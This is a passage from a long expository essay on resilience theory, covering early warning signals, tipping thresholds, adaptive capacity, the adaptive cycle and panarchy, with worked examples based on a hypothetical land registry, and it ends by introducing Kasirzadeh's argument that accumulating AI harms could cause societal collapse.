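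Both indicators rose before four of the five transformations. To see whether chance could explain this, Scheffer and colleagues generated 1,000 randomized versions of each series with the same mix of fast and slow fluctuations. The combined probability of correlations rising so consistently by chance was 0.0038.

Their comparison with the climate may be better evidence about basin size than the slowing down. The same tree rings show how much of the region could grow maize, the staple food. Bad years occurred throughout every period, and some of the worst passed without any transformation. Two of the periods ended during milder downturns than ones the same societies had survived earlier. We would expect this if the basin was shrinking, because a smaller shock would then be enough to end their way of life. A run of bad luck unrelated to the harvest could also explain it, but violence increased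 towards the end of three periods, and the authors think inequality and exhausted land had made people less willing to defend the existing order.

These results warrant caution because felled trees are a very indirect measure of how people felt about their society, and the dates of collapse were chosen by looking at the graphs. The randomized series test only whether the trends could be accidental. The sample can't be used to measure how often similar trends appear in societies that carry on, because every period in it ends in collapse.

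The exception is the last transformation, in the late 1200s, which was also the most drastic because the entire remaining farming population left the Four Corners area. It showed no consistent signal of slowing down. Scheffer and colleagues attribute the transformation to outside causes, including a severe climatic downturn, although they also note that the series is short and noisy. If they are right about the causes, slowing down preceded only the transformations in which people stayed in the region.

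In *Early Warning Signals of Social Transformation*, Spielmann, Peeples and colleagues (2016) found that the variance of settlement sizes in the same region rose before two transformations, only one of which was a critical transition. Rising variance can therefore indicate that a society is about to change greatly without indicating whether it is approaching a threshold.

### Missed thresholds and false alarms

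The toy lake's concentration returns to equilibrium at the same rate, 0.5 per year, whether the inflow is 11 or 19, because the sediment has no effect until its contribution suddenly switches on. Menck and colleagues show the same thing in a model of the Amazon. Trees return water to the air and so help to create the rain they need. Above a critical level of tree cover the forest grows back, and below it the remaining trees die. As the climate dries, the critical level rises towards the actual level and the basin shrinks, but the return rate stays constant until the basin disappears.

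Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe work on *critical speeding up*, in which a slow change narrows the basin from the sides instead of flattening its floor. As the threshold approaches, the return rate can even rise and fluctuations get smaller, so an observer looking for the usual warning signals would be reassured.

Other transitions happen while the basin is still large. A single big shock can push a system over the threshold. For example, a cyberattack could destroy 40% of the automated registry's entries, and no study of last year's fluctuations would reveal it was coming. An unlucky run of small shocks can also push a system over, and conditions can change faster than the system can follow. The speed of change matters even when there is a fold. In the simulations of *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions*, how quickly conditions worsened could significantly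 alter how detectable the signals were. People's efforts can also mask the signals. If staff notice that a registry is deteriorating and work overtime to fix each fault, recovery times will stay short until the staff are exhausted.

Even when a signal appears, it may leave little time to act. In the laboratory populations studied in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, one of three indicators rose about one generation before the collapse, while the organisms' behavior changed about two generations before. An equivalent for institutions might be to watch whether experienced staff are leaving, which requires some knowledge of the institution but much less statistics.

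False alarms are easy to produce. In *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, Jäger and Füllsack (2019) simulated twelve simple patterns of growth and decay, each with two kinds of random noise. None contained a threshold, but correlation and variance rose together in 11 of the series, including some with exponential growth. Subtracting the trend before looking for signals removed every false alarm. It also removed the apparent signal from the global temperature record. Scheffer and colleagues had subtracted the trend from their Pueblo data, so this error probably does not explain their result, but it could easily affect a hurried analysis of a fast-growing quantity.

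Even good warning signals produce mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose a collapse follows one decade in fifty, and a signal appears in 80% of the decades before a collapse and in 20% of the others. About one alarm in thirteen would then be followed by a collapse. Such a signal could still be worth having if the response is inexpensive, such as training a few more clerks, but it would be a poor reason for a drastic step such as suspending a constitution.

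### Whether there is a second regime

The width of a basin has no meaning in a system with only one basin, and the main objection to Holling's ideas after 1973 was that most of the systems people had studied showed little evidence of alternative regimes. Craig Allen, Brian Chaffin and Ahjond Garmestani, in *Reconciling Resilience*, accept that this was true at the time but attribute it largely to short records, in which regime shifts are hard to detect. They write that as the records grew longer, such evidence accumulated for many ecological systems and eventually for social ones.

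The reply is partly reasonable, since a regime that lasts for decades will not show up in ten years of data. But "many" does not mean "most", and a longer record also contains more abrupt changes of every kind, including ones that involve no second regime. A system with a single equilibrium can respond very steeply to a small change in conditions, which may look just like a regime shift on a graph. Reversing the cause distinguishes the two, because a system with one equilibrium returns along the same path.

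People have run that test on lakes, but they can seldom run it on a society, because much else has changed by the time anyone has reversed the cause. They can instead look for a feedback strong enough to sustain more than one regime in the society. Holling pointed to economic work on competing technologies, where each technology becomes more attractive as more people adopt it, so more than one outcome can be stable.

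Scheffer and colleagues give a model in which the strength of the feedback is explicit. Let A be the average attitude towards change in a society, from −1 if everyone is content to +1 if everyone wants something different. Leaving out random events, the attitude each year is

A(t) = tanh(P + c A(t − 1))

where P is how serious people think their problems are, c is the pressure to agree with everyone else, and tanh is a function that keeps the result between −1 and +1. If c is less than 1, the average attitude follows P smoothly in both directions, and there is no threshold. If c is 2, a content society stays mostly content until P reaches 0.53, and then almost everyone turns against the existing order within a few years. Bringing P back down to 0.5 does nothing. Contentment returns only when P falls below −0.53, which means that conditions have to become much better than they were when people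 were last content.

Whether this society has alternative regimes depends entirely on c, which could differ between two societies with identical problems or change within one. Archaeologists describe the Pueblo societies as highly conformist, especially after the year 1000, which makes a threshold more plausible there than among people who cared less about their neighbors' opinions. A claim that a modern institution has a threshold needs similar evidence of what would keep the institution in its failed state after the original cause had gone. The land registry would stay in its failed state because nobody records a purchase in a register that nobody trusts. Without such a feedback, an institution should recover as conditions improve, however slowly.

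## Resilience as the capacity to adapt or transform

The failed land registry stays failed only while everyone keeps to the existing rules. Calder's parliament could hire inspectors to correct the entries whether or not buyers care about them. In the model, this adds a constant k to the rate at which the register improves:

dx/dt = r x (1 − x)(x − a) + k

For the paper registry, the failed state disappears once k is above about 0.009 per year, so inspectors who restore 1% of the register each year can eventually bring it back from any condition. The automated registry has a higher threshold and declines faster below it, so its inspectors would need to restore about 34% a year. In both cases, parliament removes the failed state without directly changing the registry's current condition.

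Walker and colleagues, who distinguished latitude from precariousness, call this power *adaptability*, "the capacity of actors in a system to influence resilience". Actors can move a threshold, move the system further from it, or make the system harder to push. They can also manage how larger and smaller systems affect theirs. Their actions can raise or lower resilience, whether or not they intend it. Calder's banks reshaped the landscape when they stopped replacing their clerks. The power to reshape the landscape counts as adaptive capacity only if people can use it to keep the system working.

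*Transformability*, or transformative capacity, is "the capacity to create a fundamentally new system" when ecological, economic or social conditions have made the old one untenable. Walker and colleagues give the example of a cattle-ranching area in southeastern Zimbabwe. After many decades of ranching, the land had become worse for livestock and the terms of trade had declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s led the ranchers to merge many separate ranches into a few wildlife conservancies, which removed all the cattle and fences and earned money from tourism and hunting. The old stability landscape, whose variables were grass, shrubs and cattle, can't represent the conservancies because it leaves out the number of paying visitors, on which they depend.

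Whether ranching "failed" depends on the scale. The ranches came to an end, but people in the region kept making a living from the land. In *Resilience Thinking* (2010), Carl Folke and colleagues argued that transformation at smaller scales can make larger systems more resilient. One reason is that an experiment in one place doesn't put the whole larger system at risk, and the system's other parts can provide support if the experiment goes badly. But larger systems can also hinder transformation. Walker and colleagues again mention Zimbabwe, where autocratic rule at a higher level set back some regions that had transformed.

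### Coping, adapting and transforming

Researchers who study households and villages tend to care more about what people can do than about whether a system persists. In *Resilience*, Béné, Godfrey Wood and colleagues (2012) divide resilience into *absorptive*, *adaptive* and *transformative* capacity, and match them to the size of the shock. A family might get through one poor harvest on its savings, change its farming methods after several, and give up farming if that fails. The same shock can be larger for one household than for another. A drought in the Ethiopian highlands may force a farming household to change how it lives, while a civil servant's household in the same community only has to cope.

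Keck and Sakdapolrak (2013), in *What Is Social Resilience?*, reviewed 68 articles and arrived at a similar division, but they separate the capacities by timing and purpose. Coping happens after a shock and restores people's present well-being. Adaptation looks ahead and protects that well-being against future shocks, while transformation is meant to improve it. Transformative capacity includes a say in public decisions and the ability to shape institutions, so, unlike in Walker and colleagues' definition, people need not wait until the existing system is untenable. A poor community might cope for decades with an arrangement it would have replaced at once if it had the power.

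One capacity for resilience can weaken another. Béné and colleagues cite research in southern Africa which found that when rural communities only maintained their usual ways of coping with a variable climate, they could suppress innovation and reinforce poverty. But Béné and colleagues also object to the fashion for praising change over stability. People save money and build institutions mostly in stable periods, and they need those savings and institutions to adapt later. After Hurricane Mitch struck Central America, relatively wealthy households had rebuilt at least part of their lost assets within three years, while the effects on the poorest lasted longer. A series of small disruptions could therefore reduce adaptive capacity if it left people no stable period in which to save.

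### Preparing for known shocks and for surprises

*Specified resilience* is resilience to a known kind of shock, and general resilience also covers shocks that nobody foresaw. *General Resilience to Cope with Extreme Events* (Carpenter, Arrow and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with the 2011 tsunami in Japan. Engineers had designed the seawalls for waves up to 5.7 meters high, and the tsunami reached 14 meters. It shut down the backup diesel generators at nuclear power stations, because designers had chosen the generators' location on the assumption that the seawalls would hold. Backup power is a good example of general resilience because it is useful in many kinds of emergency, but here it depended on a defense against one particular emergency.

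The two also compete for money. In March 2021 the container ship *Ever Given* ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. Walker, Crépin and colleagues (2023), in *Response Diversity as a Sustainability Strategy*, point out that a wider canal would help with accidents like this but not with a war that closed the route. Larger stores at the destination, or other means of transport, would help with both, but they would also cost money in years when the canal stayed open.

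The same paper cites a stricter limit from control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves through feedback. For a standard class of linear feedback systems, the limit is

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0

where S(ω) is the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, and the integral covers all frequencies. If the feedback halves disturbances in one range, ln|S| is −0.69 there, so it has to be positive somewhere else. A controller that suppresses slow disturbances must therefore amplify some faster ones. The theorem doesn't say that the new weakness will be serious. Spread over a range ten times as wide, the amplification in this example is only 7%. And societies are not linear feedback systems, so for them this is a reason to look for a hidden cost, not proof that there is one.

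Even the ingredients of general resilience conflict with each other. Carpenter and colleagues recommend *modularity*, dividing a system into parts so that a shock in one does not spread to the rest. They also recommend openness to neighboring systems, which lets in help and new ideas but also shocks such as bank collapses. They describe how to balance the two in societies as an unsolved research problem.

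### Where the capacity comes from

Variety helps when the parts of a system, including parts that do the same job, react differently to a disturbance. This is called *response diversity*. On coral reefs, sea urchins and small territorial fish control algae, and so do schools of larger fish that range more widely. If a storm kills the local grazers, the larger fish can carry on. Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, each bank had diversified, but many used similar models of risk, so the sector as a whole had lost response diversity. Walker, Crépin and colleagues also describe "false" response diversity, as when fishers protect themselves against poor catches by selling and repairing fishing gear. Calder's banks could have the same false diversity if they bought reconciliation software from five vendors whose products all relied on the same AI model.

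Spare resources are the hardest part of the capacity to adapt to justify, because they look like waste until somebody needs them. They include knowledge and skills as well as money and equipment. The older clerks in Calder were one such reserve, and an efficiency review before the cyberattack might well have recommended retiring them sooner.

People in charge also need to find out about damage and have a reason to respond to it. Carpenter and colleagues list monitoring and feedback as separate conditions, which seems right. A bank's directors may receive excellent reports on how few clerks remain, but if a long outage would mostly hurt the food importers, the directors have little reason to hire more clerks.

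People can draw the wrong lesson from experience. Keck and Sakdapolrak describe research on ranchers in Australia and the United States who overestimated their ability to cope with a variable climate, which left them more vulnerable to extreme events. Surviving several ordinary droughts gives a rancher some reason for confidence, which may have contributed to the overestimate.

Finally, people who have learned the right lesson need the authority to act on it. Walker and colleagues wrote in 2004 that *adaptive management*, in which managers treat policies as experiments and revise them, has often failed because existing governance structures did not let it work. Keck and Sakdapolrak report a study of water shortages in northern California, where a community's ability to cope depended less directly on the amount of water than on how people had gained and kept control of access to it. The people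 with the power to change the present rules are often those who benefit from them. Béné and colleagues say that no definition of resilience in the literature mentions power or political processes.

### Evidence from past populations

If people learn from disruptions, a population that has been through many of them should handle the next one better. Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, looked for this pattern in 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. Like the researchers who studied Neolithic Europe, they used radiocarbon dates as an index of population. They fitted an exponential growth curve to each region's dates and simulated how much the index would vary around it by chance. They defined a downturn as a period of more than ten years in which the real index fell below the simulated range,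 and found 154 of them, with a median length of 98 years.

They gave each downturn two scores. If b is the index at the start, x is its lowest value and e is its value at the end, then

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

An index that falls from 100 to 60 and then recovers to 90 scores 0.43 for resistance and 0.6 for resilience. Neither formula includes time, so the resilience score measures how complete the recovery was by the end of the downturn, although Riris and colleagues describe it as a rate of recovery.

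Resistance and resilience scores were both higher where downturns were more frequent. Frequency explained 46% of the variance in resistance and 29% in resilience, and it was the only predictor, apart from region, that remained after the selection procedure. Farming and herding populations had more frequent downturns than groups that relied on marine foraging or a mixture of sources. Riris and colleagues suggest that the spread of farming made populations more vulnerable and that repeated exposure then made them better at coping.

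The frequency measure has a weakness. It divides each downturn's place in the region's sequence by that downturn's length, so a region's fourth downturn scores 80 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 20 if it lasted 200. Brief downturns therefore count as frequent, and they also have less time to become deep, so some of the association between frequency and resistance may come from this arithmetic. A calculation based on the time between downturns would be a better test.

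Survival could also produce the pattern without any learning. A population that dies out has no further downturns, so long sequences will tend to come from populations that were robust to begin with. The statistical models allow for differences between regions, which should reduce this problem but probably does not remove it. Riris and colleagues themselves write of "survivor populations", and they speculate that downturns gave people chances to learn about the land and to strengthen the networks they used to share knowledge.

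Cole, Bhagwat and Willis (2014), in *Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance*, found that forests also recovered faster where disturbances had been more frequent, and they suggest that the species there had evolved to respond to them. This makes the human result more plausible, but it also shows that learning is not the only explanation. Cole and colleagues warn that studies of modern, human-caused disturbance have instead found that recovery slows as disturbance increases. The Pueblo societies that Scheffer and colleagues studied are another counterexample, because surviving very bad harvests did not always prepare them for milder ones.

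These results are evidence against a simple version of the erosion argument, which assumes that disruptions only wear a society down. But they do not show that disruptions are harmless. In 86% of the downturns, the index ended below its starting level, and the next downturn often interrupted the recovery. The median downturn also lasted longer than most lives, so any benefit came too late for many of the people who were harmed.

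Calder's registry can show how disruptions might strengthen or destroy an institution. Suppose its threshold starts at 0.5, rises by 0.01 a year as the staff forget how to make repairs by hand, and falls by 0.05 each time they make one. After a decade, the threshold would be 0.35 if the staff repaired a fault every two years, 0.55 if they repaired only one, and 0.60 if software fixed every fault before they noticed. But two faults of 0.3 in quick succession would take the registry from 1 to 0.4, which is below the threshold even if learning from the first fault had lowered it to 0.45.

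### Whether the capacity explains anything

Riris and colleagues, like many others who write about resilience, infer a population's capacity from how well it came through a disturbance. The main objection is that this explains nothing. If the only evidence that Calder had adaptive capacity is that it survived the cyberattack, its adaptive capacity cannot explain why it survived. A medical student in one of Molière's plays makes the same mistake when he says that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

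The usual reply is that researchers can assess the components of the capacity before a shock. Carpenter and colleagues list nine conditions for general resilience, including diversity, reserves, monitoring and trust, with questions about each, such as whether other parts of the system could take over if a shock disabled one. An auditor in Calder could ask how many employees can settle accounts on paper, whether they have written instructions, and who may order them to start. The answers do not depend on how the next outage turns out. Indices that score countries on such components rely on the same reasoning.

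Earthquake preparedness is a rough example of an explanation that is not circular, because inspectors can check buildings before an earthquake happens. Béné and colleagues cite an average of 2,900 deaths a year in Peru and 63 in Japan from earthquakes of similar magnitude, and a report that attributes the difference to investment in preparedness. The comparison is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in many other ways and the Japanese average cannot include the 2011 tsunami.

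The reply succeeds in principle, but a long list of conditions makes it easy to fall back into circular reasoning. Suppose that each of the nine conditions is missing in half of all societies, independently of the others. Then 511 out of 512 societies would lack at least one, so after almost any collapse an analyst could find a missing condition to blame. To avoid this, the analyst has to say beforehand which conditions matter most for which shocks, and accept the result. Carpenter and colleagues drew their list from the literature and did not test its predictive power.

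Resilience is also easy to mismeasure. Most assessments of households and communities count assets, and Béné and colleagues repeat a recommendation to look at what a system *does* as well as what it *has*. Ten clerks who practice settling accounts by hand every month are more useful than fifty who learned to do it once. A surprise drill would reveal the difference in an afternoon.

A further difficulty is that almost any change can count as adaptation. If an outage led to permanent emergency rule in Calder, the new government could claim that the country had adapted to a more dangerous world. Béné and colleagues' definition of transformation would not rule this out, because it includes changes that circumstances force on people. Walker and colleagues admit that the line between a modified system and a fundamentally different one can be fuzzy. Even the ecological definitions leave some room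 for interpretation. Brand and Jax's survey, reprinted in *Community Resilience to Climate Change*, describes a version in which individual species are replaceable as long as the critical structure and processes persist, but people will disagree about which structure is critical in a society.

The farmers who left the Four Corners area in the late 1200s adapted, in the sense that they moved and found another way to live, but the society they left behind ended. So here too, a claim about resilience has to specify what is meant to be resilient and what would count as failure. For Calder, the standard might be that elections are held on schedule and no emergency decree lasts more than ninety days. Permanent emergency rule would then be a failure even if the economy did well under it.

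## The adaptive cycle and panarchy

The *adaptive cycle* is a model in which endings like that of the Four Corners farming society are a normal stage in the life of a system. Holling proposed it in 1986, drawing on his work with managed ecosystems. Systems in the model pass through growth, conservation, release and reorganization. Their own success makes them easier to tip as they mature, whereas the toy lake became fragile because farmers outside it used more fertilizer.

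### Four phases and three variables

*Potential* is what a system has accumulated, such as timber, money or skill, which limits what it could become next. *Connectedness* is how tightly the system's parts depend on and control one another. *The adaptive cycle* (Sundstrom and Allen, 2019) defines the third variable, *resilience*, as how much disturbance a system can take without moving into a new regime. Resilience in this sense is the size of the system's basin, so the adaptive cycle is partly a theory of how basins grow and shrink.

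| Phase | Potential | Connectedness | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | rises quickly | rises | falls from a high level |
| Conservation | rises slowly | rises to its peak | falls to its lowest level |
| Release | falls | falls | begins to rise |
| Reorganization | rises as freed resources find new uses | falls further | high |

*From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds* (Holling, 2004) describes the cycle in a forest, the standard example. Pioneer species spread over open ground after a fire. Over a century or more, other species replace them, and the forest stores up wood and nutrients. The stored wood is also fuel, and a fire that starts in one place can now spread through the rest, releasing in days what the forest took decades to accumulate. The soil then captures some of the nutrients, and plants that the old trees had suppressed can grow. Holling calls the first two phases the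 *front loop*, which is slow and fairly predictable, and the last two the *back loop*, which in ecosystems is faster and much harder to predict.

Sundstrom and Allen use companies as a social example of the adaptive cycle. Many small firms compete for a place in a market, and a few grow very quickly and dominate it, sometimes for decades, before they fail. Trees can grow back after a fire, but a failed company seldom returns. New firms or former minor competitors take its place, so the cycle describes the market rather than the individual company.

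In 2011 the ecologist Benjamin Burkhard and colleagues revised the adaptive cycle so that resilience does not increase at the end of release, the collapse phase. In their version, a second shock during release could be as dangerous as the first.

Holling also thought that the longer a system is "locked in", the more dramatic its collapse will be. Suppose a forest accumulates one tonne of dead wood per hectare each year, and mature trees survive any fire that burns less than 50 tonnes per hectare. Over 80 years, four fires at 20-year intervals burn 20 tonnes each and leave the trees standing. If firefighters instead put out every fire for 80 years, the next one they fail to stop burns the same 80 tonnes at once and kills the trees, so the forest has to regrow.

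### Cycles inside cycles

A forest contains many smaller cycles. Pine needles grow and fall within a few years, while stands of trees complete their cycles over decades or centuries. *Panarchy* is a model in which adaptive cycles at different scales are nested and affect one another. Holling and the ecologist Lance Gunderson presented it in a 2002 book of that name, and Holling says they took the word partly from Pan, the mischievous Greek god of nature.

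Small and large cycles influence each other. In a *revolt*, the collapse of a small, fast cycle sets off change in a larger, slower one. In *remember*, a small cycle rebuilds from what a larger one has kept, such as seeds in the soil or the rules of an old institution. Both processes were at work in Calder. A fault in one computer system came within a vote of changing how the country was governed. But parliament's rules and an accounting method older than the computers had survived the outage.

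A revolt is more likely when the larger system is in its conservation phase and the smaller cycles are nearly in step. Suppose Calder has eight banks, each of which replaces its software every four years and is fragile in the year before replacement. If the banks' schedules are independent, the chance that all eight are fragile at a given moment is (1/4)⁸, about 1 in 65,000. If they all replace their software on the same schedule, the chance is 1 in 4. The average number of fragile banks is two in both cases, so a regulator who watched only the average would see no difference.

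Sundstrom and Allen suggest that a large system can stay in the conservation phase for a long time, but only if parts of it collapse and renew themselves often enough. In a forest, for example, regrowing patches have little fuel, so they stop a fire from spreading to the whole forest. Their claim is a hypothesis, though a plausible one for forests.

### Poverty traps and rigidity traps

Systems can also get stuck in a *poverty trap*, which Rocha, Luvuno and colleagues (2020) describe in *Panarchy: ripples of a boundary concept* as a state in which potential, connectedness and resilience are all low and feedbacks keep them low. Holling's example is a society that collapsed so deeply that the family was the only social support left. Renewal then usually happens elsewhere.

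In a *rigidity trap*, all three variables are high, and there is little room for experiment. Rocha and colleagues give the example of systems that have lost their ecological resilience and depend instead on levees, flood barriers or chemical pest control, so their resilience stays high only while somebody pays for these measures.

The poverty trap exposes a problem with the third variable, resilience. If people cannot get out of a trap, it has a wide basin of attraction, so its resilience is high by the model's own definition. The low resilience presumably refers to the ability of the people in it to withstand shocks or improve their lives. The usual question of what is supposed to be resilient therefore also arises within the model.

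Economists have studied poverty traps since the 1950s, long before panarchy, and have tested which interventions help people out of them. Rocha and colleagues recommend similar work on the rest of the model, which has been tested much less.

### How good the evidence is

Gunderson and Holling presented panarchy as "a metaphor of what might be" rather than an established theory, and many researchers have used it that way. Rocha and colleagues analyzed the topics of 2,177 documents by computer and coded 42 papers by hand. About half of the 42 were conceptual or used panarchy only as a metaphor. Most of the 22 empirical cases were qualitative studies of past events. Rocha and colleagues conclude that researchers still lack methods to determine which phase a system is in or how likely it is to move to the next.

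Sundstrom and Allen are more confident, arguing that the cycle is more than a metaphor and that real systems go through it, though they acknowledge that little real data shows this. They argue that any system that organizes itself will accumulate structure, which eventually lets disturbances spread. They support this with studies of predators and prey, companies, early states and simulated evolution.

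Most of this evidence shows that growth often ends in collapse, which few people would dispute. The adaptive cycle's distinctive claim is that rising connectedness lowers resilience and so helps to cause the collapse. The example that comes closest to supporting this claim is a simulated ecosystem in which changes in the connections between species drove both growth and collapse, though evidence from a real ecosystem would be more persuasive.

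To test the claim on real data, researchers have to turn the three variables into numbers. Zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, start by asking, for every pair of variables in a system, how much the past of one helps to predict the other. They measure this with the *transfer entropy* from J to I:

T(J→I) = Σ p(iₙ₊₁, iₙ, jₙ) log [p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ, jₙ) / p(iₙ₊₁ | iₙ)]

It is zero if J adds nothing to what I's own past already reveals. The transfers that pass a statistical test become the links of a network. If T is the strength of a link and S is the sum of all the links, then

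potential = −Σ T log(T/S)

connectedness = Σ T log[T S / (T_out T_in)]

T_out is the total that the sending variable transmits, and T_in is the total that the receiving variable takes in. Suppose an economy has four links, each of strength 1, and logarithms are to base 2. If wages affect prices, prices affect imports, imports affect rents and rents affect wages, then potential and connectedness are both 8. If wages and rents each affect both prices and imports, potential is still 8 but connectedness is 0. Connectedness therefore measures how specific the links are, not how many there are. Zu Castell and Schrenk measure resilience with an eigenvalue that reflects how vulnerable the network is to losing links.

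Zu Castell and Schrenk applied the method to 19 yearly indicators for Germany, Greece and Italy during the euro crisis, from exports to car ownership. Germany appeared to go through a full cycle. Its potential and connectedness fell in 2010–2011 while its resilience rose, then potential and connectedness recovered until another breakdown in 2013. Greece seemed to enter a growth phase in 2011, just as investors were losing trust in its economy. They attribute this growth phase to outside financial help.

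The data are thin for such conclusions. They cover twelve years, and the first estimate uses seven of them, so each country has only six positions from which to identify a cycle. Chance could also produce some of the links. A second case, a plot of prairie plants in Kansas, had 39 species and so 1,482 possible links. At the 5% significance level zu Castell and Schrenk used, about 74 of these would pass the test even if no species affected any other. The plot's resilience also did not recover after a breakdown in 2013, contrary to the model.

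In *Measuring system resilience through a comparison of information- and flow-based network analyses*, Hyde, Fath and Zoller (2024) tried the method on a much longer record, 90 years of material flows on the Greek island of Samothraki. The results resembled the adaptive cycle more closely than the results of a conventional analysis of the same flows did. But the user has to choose several settings, including how many years to analyze at a time. Hyde and colleagues chose 23 years because it gave the most stable output, loosely defining stability as smooth curves "with distinguishable trends". Choosing the number of years this way is reasonable for making a graph readable, but it makes the graph weaker evidence that the trends are real.

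Ammar, Puntila-Dodd and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty, variability, and resilience*, looked for adaptive cycles in a simulated Baltic food web off the coast of Finland, under different assumptions about climate, pollution and fishing. With less nutrient pollution, the food web reorganized more often and kept more of its resilience. That fits the idea that small renewals help, although cleaner water might have caused both the reorganization and the resilience. However, their measure of resilience is mathematically equal to potential minus connectedness, so it has to fall whenever connectedness rises and potential does not. They also assumed the order of the phases, so the study could not test it.

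The strongest evidence for the adaptive cycle model may be a study of plankton, which bloom and die back quickly enough for researchers to observe many cycles. Angeler, Allen and colleagues (2015) tested predictions about reorganization, conservatism and adaptation in *Quantifying the adaptive cycle*, and all of them held. However, seasons drive much of what plankton do, and societies have no equivalent seasonal cycle.

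The model's claim that release and reorganization are shorter than growth and conservation has little support. Zu Castell and Schrenk found no general tendency of this kind, and phase lengths in the Baltic simulations were irregular. Forests often rebuild quickly, but that is not a good reason to count on other systems doing the same.

The cycle is also hard to falsify. A system that goes centuries without collapsing can be described as being in a long conservation phase, one that collapses early as the victim of an outside shock, and one that never recovers as caught in a trap. Sundstrom and Allen themselves say that movement through the phases is not rigid. A falsifiable version would have to predict, for example, that among similar banks the more tightly connected ones will fail after smaller shocks, but that prediction can be stated without referring to the cycle.

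Other objections concern power. *The geo-politics of resilience* traces how planners and companies came to see systems as constantly in crisis and in need of "perpetual management". People who see the world this way may treat a crisis as a fact of nature when it resulted from a policy somebody chose. A dominant company's owners may work hard to keep it in the conservation phase, whereas no one decides that a forest should stay there. Holling wrote that existing centers of local power resist change, and the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Resilience is critical for navigating accelerating risk* likewise warns that powerful groups may protect the status quo. But none of the model's three variables measures who benefits from an arrangement or who can end it.

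### Applying the cycle to AI

No researcher appears to have applied the adaptive cycle to AI in detail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses the phrase "adaptive cycle", but for a policy routine of identifying risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* covers related ideas such as feedback loops and cascading failures. *C.S. Holling — On AI* is a book-length treatment, but an AI model wrote it to simulate Holling's thinking, so it is not evidence of what he would have concluded. The application below is an inference from the adaptive cycle model.

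The obvious reading is that AI pushes institutions towards the late conservation phase. Automation makes them more efficient and removes spare staff, and it can tie many of them to the same few suppliers. The nearest support comes from *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's systemic environmental risks. An expert on food and water security told its researchers that farmers who rely too heavily on any one technique become less resilient. The study also warns that AI can lead to the loss of local knowledge, which communities may need to rebuild.

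But a growing system also becomes more efficient and more connected. Ammar and colleagues could not reliably tell growth from conservation, so they merged the two into one phase. The claim that AI has brought society to *late* conservation depends on telling them apart. The phase may also depend on scale, since the AI industry could be growing fast while the payment systems that use its products are old and rigid.

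People who apply the cycle to the whole world place it in release and reorganization (the "back loop") rather than late conservation. Holling wrote in 2004 that a global back loop had begun with the fall of the Berlin Wall, and he welcomed the Internet as a place for inexpensive experiments. The Club of Rome's *Civilisation could leap into a new era of superabundance* also puts industrial civilization in these phases, partly because of disruptive technologies. If observers can place the same society in different phases, the phase is a poor basis for policy.

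A second implication is that small failures are useful, though an AI outage helps only if somebody responds to it, perhaps by training clerks or buying a different backup. A forest fire removes fuel whether or not anyone learns from it, but if Calder's banks lose their reconciliation software for an afternoon and then switch it back on, they are just as dependent on it as before. The outage also has to stay small, which is harder to arrange when many banks use the same software. Regular drills would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

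AI might also lead to a trap instead of a collapse. *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) models a loop in which people rely on AI, AI produces more of the available text, and developers train new models on that text. Its three variables are human cognition, data quality and AI capability. In a simple simulation, growing reliance moves the system to an equilibrium with less diversity. This resembles a poverty trap, but the result comes from a minimal model, and the comparison is again an inference.

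The third implication is that collapse may come before renewal. Some collapses do lead to renewal, but renewal in Holling's sense need not be an improvement. He wrote that a back loop is a time when "a Gandhi or a Hitler" can transform the future. The Stockholm Resilience Centre similarly notes that the crises of a century ago produced both welfare states and fascist regimes.

### Release without renewal

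Holling wrote that the back loop, which begins with "release", leads "to renewal or, rarely, to collapse", so he treated permanent collapse as possible but unusual. He was describing natural systems and gave no count to support "rarely". Permanent collapse may also seem rarer than it is, because forests that never grew back are less likely to be used as examples of forest cycles.

Whether a system recovers depends on what survives the release and on what larger systems can supply. A burned stand of trees gets seeds from the surrounding forest, and a bankrupt company's staff can find work at other firms. The Pueblo farmers had other regions to move to. If one country's institutions collapsed today, its people might get help from abroad, but after a worldwide collapse there would be no other society to help. Sundstrom and Allen cite the archaeologist Joseph Tainter's work on fallen civilizations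 as describing what happens when a whole panarchy collapses, not just one of its smaller cycles.

Memory can also disappear before the release, as it did in Calder when the older clerks retired. Written instructions for a job cannot replace that memory if they assume an AI system will do part of the work. Sundstrom and Allen describe something similar in ecosystems, where the loss of crucial species can leave a simpler regime that cannot reorganize into the old one. Transformative capacity, the ability to build a different kind of system, would still help, but it also depends on people who have kept some skills and resources.

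The cycle therefore allows for an unrecoverable collapse but gives no way to estimate how likely one is. It can also make such a collapse look less serious than it is, because some form of renewal follows almost any disaster on a long enough timescale. Sundstrom and Allen expect that living systems would eventually become more complex again after today's extinctions, but admit that this "may provide small comfort for humans in the 21st century". If AI caused human extinction, other species might reorganize what was left, but people who worry about AI would not count that as a recovery.

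## The argument that AI harms accumulate until society collapses

Holling thought that collapse without renewal was rare. Kasirzadeh argues that AI could cause such a collapse through an accumulation of harms, none catastrophic by itself. The argument, published in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, concerns *existential catastrophes*, meaning human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential.

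Most earlier writing on AI and existential catastrophe assumes what Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, in which an extremely capable AI system causes the disaster in one abrupt event. The standard thought experiment is a system with the goal of making paperclips that takes over the resources people need to survive. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions from many AI systems, none of which has to be extremely capable, gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

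Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage. Carbon dioxide builds up because it stays in the atmosphere for a long time, so the comparison holds only for AI disruptions that have lasting effects.

### From a software fault to a war

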